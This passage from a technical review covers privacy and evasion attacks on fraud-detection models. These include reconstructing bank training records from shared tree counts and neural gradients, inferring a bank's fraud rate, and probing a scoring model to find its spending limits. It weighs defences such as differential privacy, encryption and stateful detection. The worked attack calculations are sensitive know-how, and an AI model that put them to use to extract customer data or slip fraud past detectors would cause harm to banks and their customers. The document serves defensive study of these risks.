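The attack's first phase uses the first tree. Boosted trees store the Hessian of each leaf, a sum that shows how much weight the leaf's records carried in training. Before the first tree exists, the model gives every record the same starting score p, so each record adds p(1 − p) to the Hessian. The attacker can therefore calculate

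records in the leaf = H / (p(1 − p))

G = −(v / η) × (H + λ)

frauds in the leaf = records × p − G

where H is the leaf's Hessian, v its output, η the learning rate and λ a training setting. G is the sum of the records' errors, meaning score minus label.

Suppose the predicted fraud probability p is 0.5 for every record, the learning rate η is 0.3 and the regularization term λ is 1. A leaf for foreign payments over $500 has a Hessian of 3 and an output of −0.225. Each record adds 0.25 to the Hessian, so the leaf held 12 payments. The gradient sum G is (0.225 / 0.3) × (3 + 1) = 3, so the number of frauds is 12 × 0.5 − 3 = 3. The attacker writes down 12 foreign payments over $500, labels three as fraud, and repeats the calculation for every other leaf.

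The second phase goes through the victim's later trees. A solver assigns each reconstructed record to a leaf that its known features allow, so that the errors and Hessians come as close as possible to the stored totals. Each assignment adds conditions on the record's features, so "over $500" might become "between $500 and $800".

The tests used two medical datasets, one with 5,110 records about strokes and the other with 728 about diabetes, divided among three members in most tests. A category counted as recovered if it matched exactly, and a number if it was within about a third of a standard deviation. Across the five systems and six tree depths, the attack recovered between 73.05% and 86.86% of the stroke data. The best result, 95.63%, covers only the five most important features, including the label. On the diabetes data, which has only numerical features, the range was 54.45% to 73.37%.

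These percentages include values that an attacker could have guessed, and the tests don't show how well the attack would work on payments. Only 4.87% of the stroke records were actual strokes, so the researchers added artificial cases to balance the classes. The recovered data presumably includes some of these. With millions of payments, a leaf may hold thousands of records instead of twelve, which reveals much less about any one of them. But the attack on FedTree was almost as accurate with 30 members as with three.

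Di Gennaro and colleagues tested differential privacy on the diabetes data, using FedTree:

| Privacy budget for each shared update | Model's ROC-AUC | Data recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.810 | 72.8% |
| 1 | 0.781 | 70.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.650 | 61.6% |
| 0.125 | 0.605 | 54.4% |

They conclude that differential privacy is not enough on its own, because the attack still recovered 54.4% of the data when the model was nearly useless. But guessing may do about as well, so the last row is weak evidence of a leak. The second row is more worrying, because the noise had already made the model worse but had barely affected the attack. The dataset was also very small, and the same noise would do less damage to a model trained on many more records.

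They propose that the server send members only the chosen tests and leaf outputs, and keep the summed errors and Hessians to itself. They have not tried this. It would hide the number of records in each leaf, but a leaf's output would still roughly indicate the leaf's share of frauds.

### Recovering records from a neural network's updates

In their federated fraud experiment, Roth and colleagues used a neural network, which has no leaves or counts. The network's weak point is the updates that members send to the server. In the simplest form of federated training, a bank sends a gradient, which shows how each parameter should change to reduce the error on a batch of its records.

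Logistic regression shows how shared gradients can leak a training record. For a single payment, the gradient for each weight is the error times the feature, and the gradient for the constant is the error alone. If the model scores a $900 fraud at 0.2, the error is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the bank sends −720 for the amount and −0.8 for the constant. The server divides the first by the second and gets $900. If the batch also contains a genuine $30 payment that scored 0.1, the totals become −717 and −0.7, and dividing them gives about $1,024, which matches neither payment.

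Training a neural network involves sending the server far more numbers, which gives it more information for reconstructing records. In gradient inversion, the server invents a batch of records, calculates the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until that gradient matches the one it received. *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) adapts this to tables. Its attack represents each categorical feature as a set of probabilities, which it can adjust gradually during the search. It also repeats the search from many random starting points, matches up the resulting records and takes the median of each feature. Values on which the searches agree are probably right, so the attacker can tell which parts of the result to trust.

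Here are the results on US census records:

| Records in the batch | Features recovered | Random guessing | Most certain quarter: categories | Most certain quarter: numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.9% | 99.7% | 97.2% |
| 32 | 79.3% | 58.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| 128 | 71.4% | 61.2% | 94.3% | 93.5% |

The paper's headline result, over 90% accuracy with 128 records, covers only the quarter of the features the attack was most certain about. Across all features, the attack was about ten percentage points more accurate than guessing from the frequency of each value. That quarter may also include values that are easy to guess because most people share them. Vero and colleagues suggest that an attack on cooperating US banks could affect at least 65 million people. They get this figure by taking a quarter of 260 million adults, but the quarter in their result is a share of features,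 not people.

The attack depends on several assumptions:

- **The server sees each member's own update.** Secure aggregation hides it, but Di Gennaro and colleagues cite an attack called Loki that works anyway.
- **The labels are known.** The figures above assume that the server has the true labels. Estimating them made little difference for large batches, but reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 86.7% for eight records.
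- **The network is new.** Accuracy on batches of 32 fell from 79.1% in the first pass through the data to 64.5% in the fifteenth. A server could simply attack in the first round.
- **The network is large enough.** A network with three layers of 400 neurons leaked 89.6% of the features in batches of 32, while the attack on a linear model did worse than guessing.
- **The update covers few records.** Under federated averaging, where members train for a while before sending anything, the attack recovered 73% to 81% of a member's data. But that member had only 32 records.

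Each simulated bank in the NVIDIA FLARE experiment had 200,000 payments, so an update that combines all of them would be much harder to invert. A federation that sends an update after every small batch would match these tests much more closely. Adding random noise to the gradients cut the attack's accuracy to 58.0% on batches of 32, the same as guessing, while lowering the network's own accuracy by only 0.2 points. This noise doesn't provide the formal guarantee of differential privacy, and smaller batches needed more of it.

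Later attacks have weakened some of these limits. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have extended gradient inversion to large batches and to leaks that build up over several rounds of training. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) recovered exact records and labels from tabular data at large batch sizes. Their attack uses the boundaries at which neurons switch on or off. If the server can isolate a single record between two boundaries, it can recover that record by division, as in the one-payment example. The method also certifies that a recovered record is correct, so the attacker no longer has to judge whether a plausible row of numbers is real.

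### Estimating an institution's fraud rate

In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a fact about the whole training set, such as a bank's fraud rate or the share of its customers who have loans. A competitor may want such facts and have no interest in individual records. A high fraud rate would embarrass a bank and could also show criminals where controls are weak.

Some models directly reveal the fraud rate in their training data. The first node of a scikit-learn tree stores the number of frauds and genuine payments in its training sample, and the first phase of TimberStrike produces the same totals for boosted trees. In a federation of two banks, each can subtract its own counts from the totals to find the other's. If the totals are 400,000 payments including 2,400 frauds, and one bank contributed 200,000 payments including 1,000 frauds, the other had 1,400 frauds in 200,000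 payments, a rate of 0.7%. With more members, subtraction gives only the average rate of the others. A bank that discards most of its genuine payments before training also hides its true rate, because the counts then describe the reduced dataset.

Without stored counts, the scores themselves can give the rate away. For a well-calibrated model,

score / (1 − score) = (r / (1 − r)) × evidence

where r is the fraud rate in the training data and "evidence" is how many times more common such a payment is among frauds than among genuine payments. If the evidence is 500, the payment scores about 0.33 when r is 0.1% and 0.50 when r is 0.2%. A competitor could compare the shared model's scores with those of a model trained on data with a known fraud rate. But a difference in scores may also mean that the two banks' customers behave differently.

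The general method uses shadow models, the stand-ins that membership attacks also rely on. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models*, describe it in three steps:

1. The attacker draws many samples from similar data, some with a high value of the secret property and some with a low one, and trains a shadow model on each.
2. The attacker trains a second classifier to predict the property from a shadow model's parameters, or from its answers to a fixed set of queries. Two neural networks can behave identically with their neurons in a different order, so some attacks sort the neurons first.
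3. The attacker gives this classifier the parameters or answers of the real model.

A shared model can reveal facts about columns that it does not predict. Yang and colleagues used 45,211 customer records from a Portuguese bank's telemarketing campaigns. The shared model predicted whether a customer would open a long-term deposit, and the attacker tried to find out whether more than 5% of customers had defaulted on credit. A fraud model could leak the make-up of a bank's customers in the same way.

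The paper's main subject is a defence against attackers who adapt. Its simulated attacker gives more weight to the shadow models that most resemble the shared one. The owner then changes the shared model's parameters to maximise

attacker's error − λ × model's own error

where λ sets how much the model's performance matters. The attacker retrains against the changed model, the owner adjusts it again, and the process continues until neither side changes much. To save time, the owner trains only 100 shadow models and estimates the parameters of another 400 from them. This cut the time for the whole procedure from 544 to 142 seconds in the version that defends against an attacker with the parameters.

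After this treatment, the attack gave the right answer for 55% of the models when the attacker had the parameters and for 52% when they had only the answers to queries. The question had two possible answers, so this is close to guessing. When the owner prepared only for attackers who do not adapt, the figures were 60% and 61%. The defended models were about 90% accurate on the deposit task, but this is weak evidence that they remained useful. About 88% of customers in this dataset turned the deposit down, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been nearly as accurate.

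The experiment also gave the attacker other records from the same bank. A real competitor would instead have its own customers' data, and Yang and colleagues point out that this mismatch weakens ordinary attacks. But the owner has to choose which fact to protect, and a bank that trains its model to hide the default rate may still reveal how many customers have a mortgage.

### The attacks compared

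| Attack | Access needed | Data size shown | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest reconstruction (Ferry and colleagues) | The forest's parameters, including the counts in each node | 100 records in the main tests, up to 1,500 in others | Every feature without bootstrap sampling; about 90% to 95% of the data with it |
| TimberStrike (Di Gennaro and colleagues) | Membership of a federation that trains boosted trees | 5,110 stroke records and 728 diabetes records | 73% to 87% of the stroke data; 54% to 73% of the diabetes data |
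| TabLeak (Vero and colleagues) | The server's view of one member's update to a neural network | Batches of 8 to 128 census records | 95% of features in the smallest batches and 71% in the largest |
| Property inference (Yang and colleagues) | The model's parameters or its answers to 1,000 queries, plus similar data | Models trained on 10,000 customer records | Whether the default rate was above 5%, with 52% to 55% success against defended models |

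## Privacy budgets and encrypted training

Institutions that train a model together can add random noise during training, which limits what the finished model reveals about any single record. They can also use cryptography or special hardware to hide the messages they exchange. Noise makes the model less accurate, and encryption does not protect the finished model, so some designs use both.

### What a privacy budget promises

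Differential privacy compares what happens with and without one record. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. When ε is close to 0, the procedure is almost equally likely to produce any given model with or without the record.

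The noise has to be scaled to the most that one record could change the result. Suppose a bank publishes the number of frauds in a leaf of a decision tree. One payment changes this count by at most 1, so the bank can add noise from a Laplace distribution with an average size of 1/ε. If the true count is 3, the published count would typically be off by about 1 at an ε of 1, and by about 10 at an ε of 0.1.

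The limit on membership inference follows from the definition. Let D contain the target's record and D′ leave it out, and let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to conclude that the record was there. Then P(M(D) in S) is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) and P(M(D′) in S) is its false-positive rate (FPR), so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This holds for the likelihood-ratio attack and for any future attack. The table applies it at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and leaves out δ. The last column assumes that 1% of the people tested are in the training data.

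| Privacy budget ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Highest share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 17% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 60% |
| 8 | no limit | 91% |

At an ε of 8, the formula gives an upper limit of 298% on the true-positive rate, which rules nothing out. Swapping D and D′ lowers the limit only to 99.97%.

A privacy budget too large to give a meaningful guarantee can still stop known attacks. Wahdany and colleagues defended the foundation model TabPFN by splitting the private records among many copies of it, so that each record could affect only one copy's votes. The copies vote on labels for invented records, and the system adds noise to the vote totals before releasing those records with the winning labels as a new context. The likelihood-ratio attack then did little better than guessing at an ε of 1 or 10, although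 the formal guarantee at 10 is practically meaningless. The model's balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%, fell from 76.7% to 71.2% at an ε of 10 and to 55.6% at an ε of 1. A bank that chooses the larger budget keeps most of the accuracy, but has evidence of protection only against the attacks tried so far.

The value of δ should also be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition of differential privacy. The sample code that Roth and colleagues give for their federated fraud model sets δ to 0.00001. With that value, a procedure could publish an average of two payments from a bank with 200,000 and still meet the guarantee. Their noise does not cause this, but the guarantee alone does not rule it out.

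### Protecting a payment, a customer or a bank

Roth and colleagues protected single payments. If each record has a budget of ε, applying the definition of differential privacy k times gives a group of k records a budget of k × ε. A customer with 100 payments in the training data therefore has a budget of 100 when each payment has a budget of 1. To give that customer a budget of 1, the bank would have to add about 100 times as much noise or cap the number of payments each customer contributes. Aggregated features weaken even the protection of one payment, because a payment also enters the customer's averages in later records.

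Privacy budgets also add up over repeated releases. If a consortium releases a new model each quarter, trained on the same payments with an ε of 1 each time, the total ε can reach 4 by the end of the year. The cap on the true-positive rate in the table's setting then rises from 0.27% to 5.5%. Analysing a released model does not increase ε. Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024) state both rules in *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance*.

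Protecting a whole bank takes far more noise. The usual method, client-level differential privacy, caps the size of each participant's update and adds enough noise to hide any one update. If 10,000 phones train a model together, each contributes a ten-thousandth of the average and a little noise hides it, but in a federation of five banks each contributes a fifth, so hiding it takes much more.

It is not always clear which unit a published privacy budget protects. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, 2026) calls a system with an ε of 1.2 "client-level", but calibrates its noise to one explanation of one transaction, which does not hide everything a bank contributed.

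Noise that protects individual records does little to hide a bank's fraud rate from a competitor. If the bank had 1,400 frauds in 200,000 payments, a fraud count published with an ε of 1 would typically be off by one, and the rate would still come out at 0.7%.

### Why rare frauds suffer most

Noise distorts statistics about small groups the most. Suppose a bank has 20 frauds and 9,980 genuine payments, caps every amount at $1,000, and publishes the average amount of each class. One payment can move the genuine average by about 10 cents and the fraud average by $50, so at an ε of 1 the typical errors are 10 cents and $50. Training a model repeats this problem over many steps and many parameters.

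Developers often deal with rare frauds by copying them until the classes are balanced. Rosenblatt and colleagues show that this multiplies the privacy budget, ε, by the number of times each fraud appears. To balance the two-day card dataset, each of its 492 frauds would have to appear 578 times, so a procedure with a nominal ε of 1 would have an ε of 578. SMOTE, which creates artificial frauds by blending real ones, also raises ε, from 1 to 213 in an example with 25 features.

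Giving frauds more weight during training is safer if the procedure limits each record's influence after applying the weights. Of the four private methods Rosenblatt and colleagues compared, the one that ranked first on seven of eight measures was to generate artificial data with differential privacy and then train an ordinary XGBoost model on it. But the largest of their eight datasets had 11,183 records, and the method becomes impractical with many features.

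The most direct recent measurement of how privacy affects fraud detection is a federated experiment by Roth and colleagues. They capped each payment's influence on each training step and added noise to the total. Mean F1 fell from 0.920 without these protections to 0.791 at an ε of 1. If precision and recall were equal, a bank with 1,000 frauds would catch 791 of them instead of 920, and its false alarms would rise from 80 to 209.

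Even at an ε of 50, which guarantees practically no privacy, F1 fell to 0.889, compared with 0.879 at an ε of 10. About three-quarters of the loss at 10 had already occurred at 50, where the noise is much smaller. The cap on corrections during training may be responsible, since frauds tend to produce the largest corrections and so lose the most. The loss in F1 could be larger on real frauds than on these artificial ones.

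Private training may cause a model to miss an isolated fraud. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example with 1,000 points of one class and a single distant point of another. A model trained without privacy classified the lone point correctly, while private models at budgets of 7, 3 and 1 got it wrong and became more confident in the wrong answer. A bank that sends only uncertain cases to investigators would not send them a fraud that its model had confidently misclassified.

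When fraud is rare, it is hard even to publish how well a detector performs while protecting individual records. *Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data* (2025) explains that one record can, in the worst case, shift a detector's AUC across its full range. The usual remedy is to split the data and score each part separately, so that each record affects only one part's score. One of the paper's datasets has 11 fraudsters among more than 6,000 accounts, so splitting it into five parts leaves two or three in each.

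### Reconstructing records from private forests

*Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* tested whether noise stops the solver-based attack on random forests. The researchers built forests of 1 to 30 trees with privacy budgets (ε) from 0.1 to 30. They chose the tests in each tree at random, so only the leaf counts used up the budget. Every tree was trained on the same records, so the trees had to share the budget. With 30 trees and a total ε of 1, each count received noise with an average size of 30, in a dataset of only 100 records.

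The attack treats the noise as one more unknown. The solver looks for a dataset that fits the forest and requires the most probable noise, by maximising

sum over all leaves and classes of ln p(published count − guessed true count)

where p is the probability of noise of that size. The attacker must have the forest's parameters and know ε. The table gives the percentage of yes-or-no features that the attack recovered correctly from forests whose trees were five levels deep.

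| Privacy budget ε | Criminal records, 5 trees | Criminal records, 30 trees | Credit card defaults, 5 trees | Credit card defaults, 30 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79 | 68 | 74 | 61 |
| 1 | 85 | 73 | 77 | 68 |
| 5 | 92 | 75 | 82 | 71 |
| 10 | 94 | 91 | 83 | 81 |
| 30 | 94 | 93 | 84 | 87 |
| Random guessing | 79 | 79 | 74 | 74 |

With five trees, the attack beat guessing at every privacy budget from 1 upwards. At a budget of 0.1 it did no better than guessing, but those forests had so much noise that they often predicted no better than always choosing the more common class. Most of the forests that predicted better than that also leaked information. The exceptions had either a single tree, which contains little information, or 20 to 30 trees, whose counts were very noisy but whose errors partly cancelled out in the combined prediction.

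The conflict between privacy and accuracy may be due in large part to the tiny training sets. Noise of size 30 ruins a tree trained on 100 records but hardly affects a leaf that holds thousands of payments. It would still overwhelm the count in a leaf with three frauds. The guessing baseline also does not account for how common each value is, so part of the attack's gain may come from learning general facts about the data, which differential privacy does not hide.

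Newer private forests lose less accuracy. *Lumberjack* (Lebeda, Erb and colleagues, 2026) grows deep random trees and uses part of the privacy budget to decide where to stop splitting them. A single tree splits a group further only if it has about 58 records or more at an ε of 1, or 494 at an ε of 0.1. On datasets of 48,842 to 378,817 people, where the rarer class made up at least 24% of the records, these forests often beat an ordinary decision tree trained without privacy, though not an ordinary forest. A fraud scheme with ten known cases, however, would probably stay grouped with similar genuine payments.

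Lebeda and colleagues also found privacy errors in more than ten earlier papers on private forests, so a stated budget may be wrong. Boosted trees, the other common choice for fraud detection, are harder to protect because each tree depends on the ones before it and the budgets add up along the sequence, according to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025).

### What encryption hides, and from whom

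Secure aggregation hides each bank's update from the server. Suppose three banks want to add up their updates to one parameter, which are 5, 2 and 9. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 40, A and C choose 13, and B and C choose 27, the server receives

- from A: 5 + 40 + 13 = 58
- from B: 2 − 40 + 27 = −11
- from C: 9 − 13 − 27 = −31

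The server gets the correct total, 16, but cannot work out any bank's own number. This blocks TabLeak in its basic form, but not TimberStrike, whose attacker is a member. If the server colludes with all the banks but one, they can subtract their numbers from the total to find the last bank's update.

Multi-party computation extends the idea to other calculations. A bank with a risk score of 70 could split it into 112, −65 and 23 and give each piece to a different computer. No single piece reveals the score, but the computers can calculate with the pieces and combine the results. Multiplication requires the computers to exchange messages, which makes large models slow. Homomorphic encryption instead lets one computer calculate directly on encrypted numbers. *Privacy-Preserving Graph-Based Machine Learning with Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) describes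 a system by Egmond and colleagues that combines the two methods so that banks can update account risk scores across a network without showing one another the scores.

In confidential computing, the processor decrypts the data only inside a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read, and it can prove to the banks which program is running there. The banks have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from these protected areas.

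| Technique | Hides | From whom | Remains visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Each bank's update | The server | The combined update and the model |
| Multi-party computation | Inputs and intermediate results | Every participant, unless too many collude | The agreed result |
| Homomorphic encryption | Inputs and results | The computer that does the calculation | The result, to whoever holds the key |
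| Confidential computing | Data during processing | The machine's operator | Whatever the program releases |
| Record-level differential privacy | The influence of one record | Everyone who receives the model | Fraud rates, general patterns and the decision boundary |

The four techniques based on encryption or hardware protect the calculation and then deliver its result. If that result is a fraud model, every member that receives it can run the same membership and reconstruction attacks as if the banks had trained it without these protections.

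Encryption can, however, reduce the noise that a private model needs. If the server sees each bank's update, every bank must add enough noise to protect itself, but if the server sees only the total, each bank can add just a share. With 13 banks, the noise in the combined update is then about 3.6 times smaller (the square root of 13). *Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications* (2020), from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, combines encryption and noise in a similar way and demonstrates the protocol with a logistic regression on real credit card fraud data.

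### A winning design from the US-UK challenge

The British and American governments ran a prize competition for privacy technology, with a financial-crime track based on artificial payment data from Swift. Swift had the payments, while the banks had the account records, including warning flags that were highly informative about anomalies. Federated averaging does not fit this split because it assumes that every member has the same kinds of information. *A Privacy-Preserving Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Financial Crime Detection* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) presents a system designed for the same kind of split.

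Perez, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Differentially Private Embedding Models in Distributed Fraud Prevention Systems*, describe a winning entry by the fraud-detection company Featurespace and two universities. It scores a payment in four steps:

1. Swift asks the sending and receiving banks about the two accounts.
2. Each bank runs its own neural network on the account's record, which produces a short list of numbers called an embedding.
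3. The bank limits the size of the embedding, adds Laplace noise and sends it to Swift.
4. Swift's model combines both embeddings with the payment's details and produces a score.

During training, Swift sends each bank a gradient that shows how its embedding should change, and the bank adjusts its network. The bank adds the noise before the embedding leaves its systems, so it does not have to trust Swift with the original. This variant is called local differential privacy.

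The data held about four million payments, 0.12% of them anomalous. Perez and colleagues also tested a version of the design on real card payments from a Western European country. In that test, the banks that issued the cards sent noisy cardholder profiles to a firm that processes payments for shops. The table shows the results, with recall measured at the threshold that flags 0.1% of genuine payments.

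| Privacy budget ε | Swift data: PR-AUC | Swift data: recall | Card payments: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0.815 | 95.8% | 68.1% |
| 1 | 0.860 | 96.2% | 69.7% |
| 5 | 0.898 | 97.0% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.904 | 97.2% | 75.3% |
| No noise, central system | 0.907 | 97.2% | 75.5% |

At a budget close to 0, the banks' contributions are pure noise, so the first row shows how the scoring model performs without them. On the Swift data, an ε of 1 kept about half of the PR-AUC improvement that the banks' records could bring, and an ε of 5 kept about nine-tenths. On card payments, an ε of 1 kept only a fifth of the improvement in recall. The paper also reports PR-AUC values of 0.86 to 0.90 for card payments. Those values are impossible with recall this low and the stated fraud rate of 0.0076%, so the test data probably contained a larger share of frauds.

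The attacks did poorly against the noisy embeddings. In one, the attacker trained a network on real pairs of embeddings and transactions to reconstruct the latest transaction from its embedding. On the card data, the reconstructions explained an average of 40% of the variation across features without noise, 7% at an ε of 5 and none at an ε of 1. But at an ε of 5, they still explained 40% of the variation in the most exposed feature.

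The budget appears to cover one published embedding. If a bank adds fresh noise for each payment, an account with ten payments uses up to ten times the budget. Swift adds no noise to the gradients it returns, although they depend on whether each payment was labelled as an anomaly. Swift's own payments have no formal protection in the scoring model either, so the design is better suited to a network that keeps this model to itself than to one that gives every member a copy.

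### A private model still has a boundary to find

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, whereas a decision boundary reflects patterns that many records share. A useful private model has to keep those patterns. Suppose a bank trains the three-feature model from the earlier sections with noise and gets slightly different parameters:

score = 0.0038 × amount + 1.3 × foreign address + 0.7 × recent purchases

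The threshold is still 3. A fraudster with these parameters can calculate that a payment with a foreign address and one recent purchase passes at any amount under about $263, compared with $250 in the original model. The noise moved the limit once, during training, and the fraudster can find the new limit the same way as the old one, by calculation or by testing payments.

Rosenblatt and colleagues plotted the boundaries of several private models trained on 1,000 artificial points at an ε of 1. XGBoost trained on private artificial data kept a rough boundary between the classes. A private neural network assigned every point to the common class, and a fraud detector that did the same would miss even undisguised fraud. A private logistic regression reversed the two classes.

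If the banks in the prize-winning design added fresh noise to each embedding when scoring a payment, the same payment could pass once and fail the next time, and a search for the exact limit would give inconsistent answers. A fraudster could respond by staying further below the limit and stealing less. Perez and colleagues tested attacks on privacy, not evasion, so their results do not show how much the noise would help.

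## Limiting what a live system's answers reveal

A bank or scoring service that keeps its model to itself still has to respond to each payment, and a fraudster can learn from every response. The operator can reveal less in each response, limit how many responses anyone gets, or watch for people testing the system. None of these measures affects a consortium member with a copy of the model, who can run tests in private.

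### Putting less into each answer

A bank may refuse a payment because of a wrong security code, an empty account, a report of theft or a high fraud score. The payment company Stripe lists about 50 such reasons in its documentation for merchants. It tells them to show the customer only a generic decline for four of them: suspected fraud, a lost card, a stolen card and a match with the merchant's own block list. Merchants may still explain ordinary errors, such as an expired card.

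The generic message makes it harder for a fraudster to tell a cancelled card from a payment that scored too high. It still reveals a little, because a fraudster who gets no explanation can rule out the ordinary errors. It also leaves honest customers whose payments the model misjudged unsure whether to try again, use another card or call the bank. Merchants see more than customers do. According to Stripe's *Declines*, the merchant's record of a declined payment includes a risk level and can show that a rule in Radar, Stripe's fraud tool, blocked it. A fraudster who controls a merchant account would see this too.

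A scoring service can return a decision instead of a score. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, this made copying a logistic regression take about 50 times as many queries. But clients then can't set their own thresholds, so a bank with spare investigators has to accept the same cut-off as a bank that blocks cards automatically.

Withholding scores slows copying but doesn't prevent it. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a type of classifier from examples, an attacker can efficiently copy it from its decisions. But in the proof, a good copy is one that agrees with the original on ordinary inputs, and that agreement is a poor guide to how useful the copy is for planning frauds.

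Rounding is a compromise. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, say that a defender can easily counter score-based attacks by truncating the scores or adding noise. The two-feature logistic model from the section on copying shows how much depends on the amount of rounding, because an attacker can calculate its spending limits from three exact scores. Here are the limits the attacker would calculate from the same three payments with rounded scores:

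| Scores returned | Limit with no recent purchases | Limit with one recent purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $750 | $550 |
| Rounded to two decimals | $757 | $561 |
| Rounded to one decimal | $713 | $713 |

Rounding scores to two decimals hardly helps the defender. With one decimal, the attacker wrongly concludes that recent purchases don't matter, but can then search for the amounts at which the rounded score changes, such as $316, where it moves from 0.1 to 0.2. Three such searches of about ten queries each recover the model almost exactly, so rounding to one decimal raises the number of queries needed from three to about 30. The rounding also harms clients who can review only the most suspicious 0.1% of payments, because they can no longer rank the highest-scoring payments.

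Delaying answers hinders searches in which each test depends on the previous result. The earlier search for a spending limit takes ten payments with immediate answers. If answers arrive once a day, a fraudster who can wait only two days needs 62 payments, and one who can wait only one day needs 1,023. Shops can't keep customers waiting at the checkout, though. A bank can approve a purchase and block the card later, as in the Fraud Detection Handbook's design, but by then the thief may have the goods.

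### Limiting the number of tests and how long the results stay useful

Banks and payment firms also limit how often someone can try to pay. Stripe's list of refusals includes one for too many PIN attempts and one for a payment that repeats the amount and card details of a very recent one. The duplicate check can block a customer who meant to buy the same thing twice.

Limiting the number of payments per card mainly hinders a fraudster who is trying to avoid refusals. If each card allows ten payments, the dollar-by-dollar search needs up to 103 cards instead of one or two. A binary search already uses up several cards through refusals, so the limit would make little difference to it.

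Limits per device are easier to escape, since Kireev and colleagues put the cost of changing device type at only 10 cents. A limit per merchant can stop a card-testing run through one checkout, but it would also block genuine sales at a shop that has just released concert tickets.

A scoring service would naturally apply limits to each client account. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) cites a defence called SEAT that forced an attacker to create up to 65 accounts to copy one model. Creating 65 accounts is easy if each needs only an email address, but much harder if the service checks each merchant's business registration and bank details.

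Retraining a model makes a fraudster's knowledge of it outdated. A bank that retrains weekly instead of quarterly gives a fraudster one-thirteenth as long to recover the cost of copying its model.

A new model trained on similar payments may have nearly the same decision boundary as the old one. In Carminati and colleagues' study, attackers did about as well with old transfers as with the detector's own training records. Retraining can even help the attacker, because frauds that the bank accepted enter the new training data labeled as genuine payments. This happened in Paladini and colleagues' simulations. A bank can wait for investigators to correct those labels, but then it has to retrain less often.

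### Recognising a series of tests

An operator can also look for the pattern that testing leaves across many queries. Researchers call this stateful detection, because the system remembers earlier queries instead of judging each one alone. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, introduced the idea for image classifiers. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe the usual steps:

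1. Reduce the incoming query to a short fingerprint that stays similar when the query changes slightly.
2. Compare the fingerprint with those of earlier queries, and store it.
3. If it is too close to earlier ones, reject the query or ban the account.

Chen and colleagues' detector averages the distance from each new query to the 50 most similar queries from the same account. An attacker can defeat it by spreading queries over many accounts so that no account has enough similar ones. *Blacklight* (2020) adds that the detector clears its memory after each detection, so it catches only a small share of an attack's queries.

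The Blacklight system instead compares each query with queries from all users, so an attacker gains no advantage from extra accounts. It rejects matching queries and clears its memory about once a day. Its designers estimate that the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for each reset.

Feng and colleagues then showed that an attacker can learn from the rejections what the detector counts as similar. Adapted attacks raised the success rate against four such defences from almost 0% to almost 100%. Lee and colleagues found another weakness in Blacklight, which uses a fast approximation of similarity. They constructed queries that were close to one another but that the approximation treated as different.

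Their own detector keeps the matching partly random and secret, then checks whether the scores of similar queries depend on one another over time. In an attack they do, because the attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers. Scores for similar but innocent queries, such as frames from a security camera, should not show this dependence. In their tests on images, the detector found up to 100% of attack sequences with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier system.

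Even a 6% false-alarm rate would be too high for a bank. Suppose the bank checks the recent payments of 10,000 cards, ten of which criminals are using for tests. The detector would flag all ten and about 600 innocent cardholders. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that comparing queries one by one produces false alarms when harmless queries are alike, as payments for the same subscription are. The second clue is weaker too, since an honest customer whose payment just failed may well try a smaller amount.

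How banks share a model affects which of a fraudster's tests they can see. A central scoring service receives every client's queries and can match them across banks. Banks that each run their own copy of a federated model see only their own payments, so a fraudster can spread tests among them. To match tests across the consortium, the banks would have to pool payment records, or at least fingerprints of them, which federated learning was meant to avoid. None of these detectors can identify a fraudster who prepares an attack on a surrogate model and submits only the finished payment.

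### Giving a suspected tester false scores

An operator could also return misleading scores. *Fraud Score Manipulation in Self-Defense of Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Learning* (Zoldi and Liu, 2021) describes a way to do this, patented for FICO, whose Falcon system scores payments for banks. In its example, the bank acts on scores of 950 and above. The system picks random payments that scored from 940 to 949 and swaps their scores with those of payments that scored from 0 to 9. It then swaps scores from 930 to 939 with scores from 10 to 19, and so on. Every swap is below the threshold, so the bank's decisions stay the same, and the overall distribution of scores doesn't change.

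The system swaps scores across the threshold only when an abnormal volume of queries or improbable combinations of data indicate that someone is testing it. Swapping scores could let real frauds through, so the patent suggests sending an error code that warns the bank to ignore the output.

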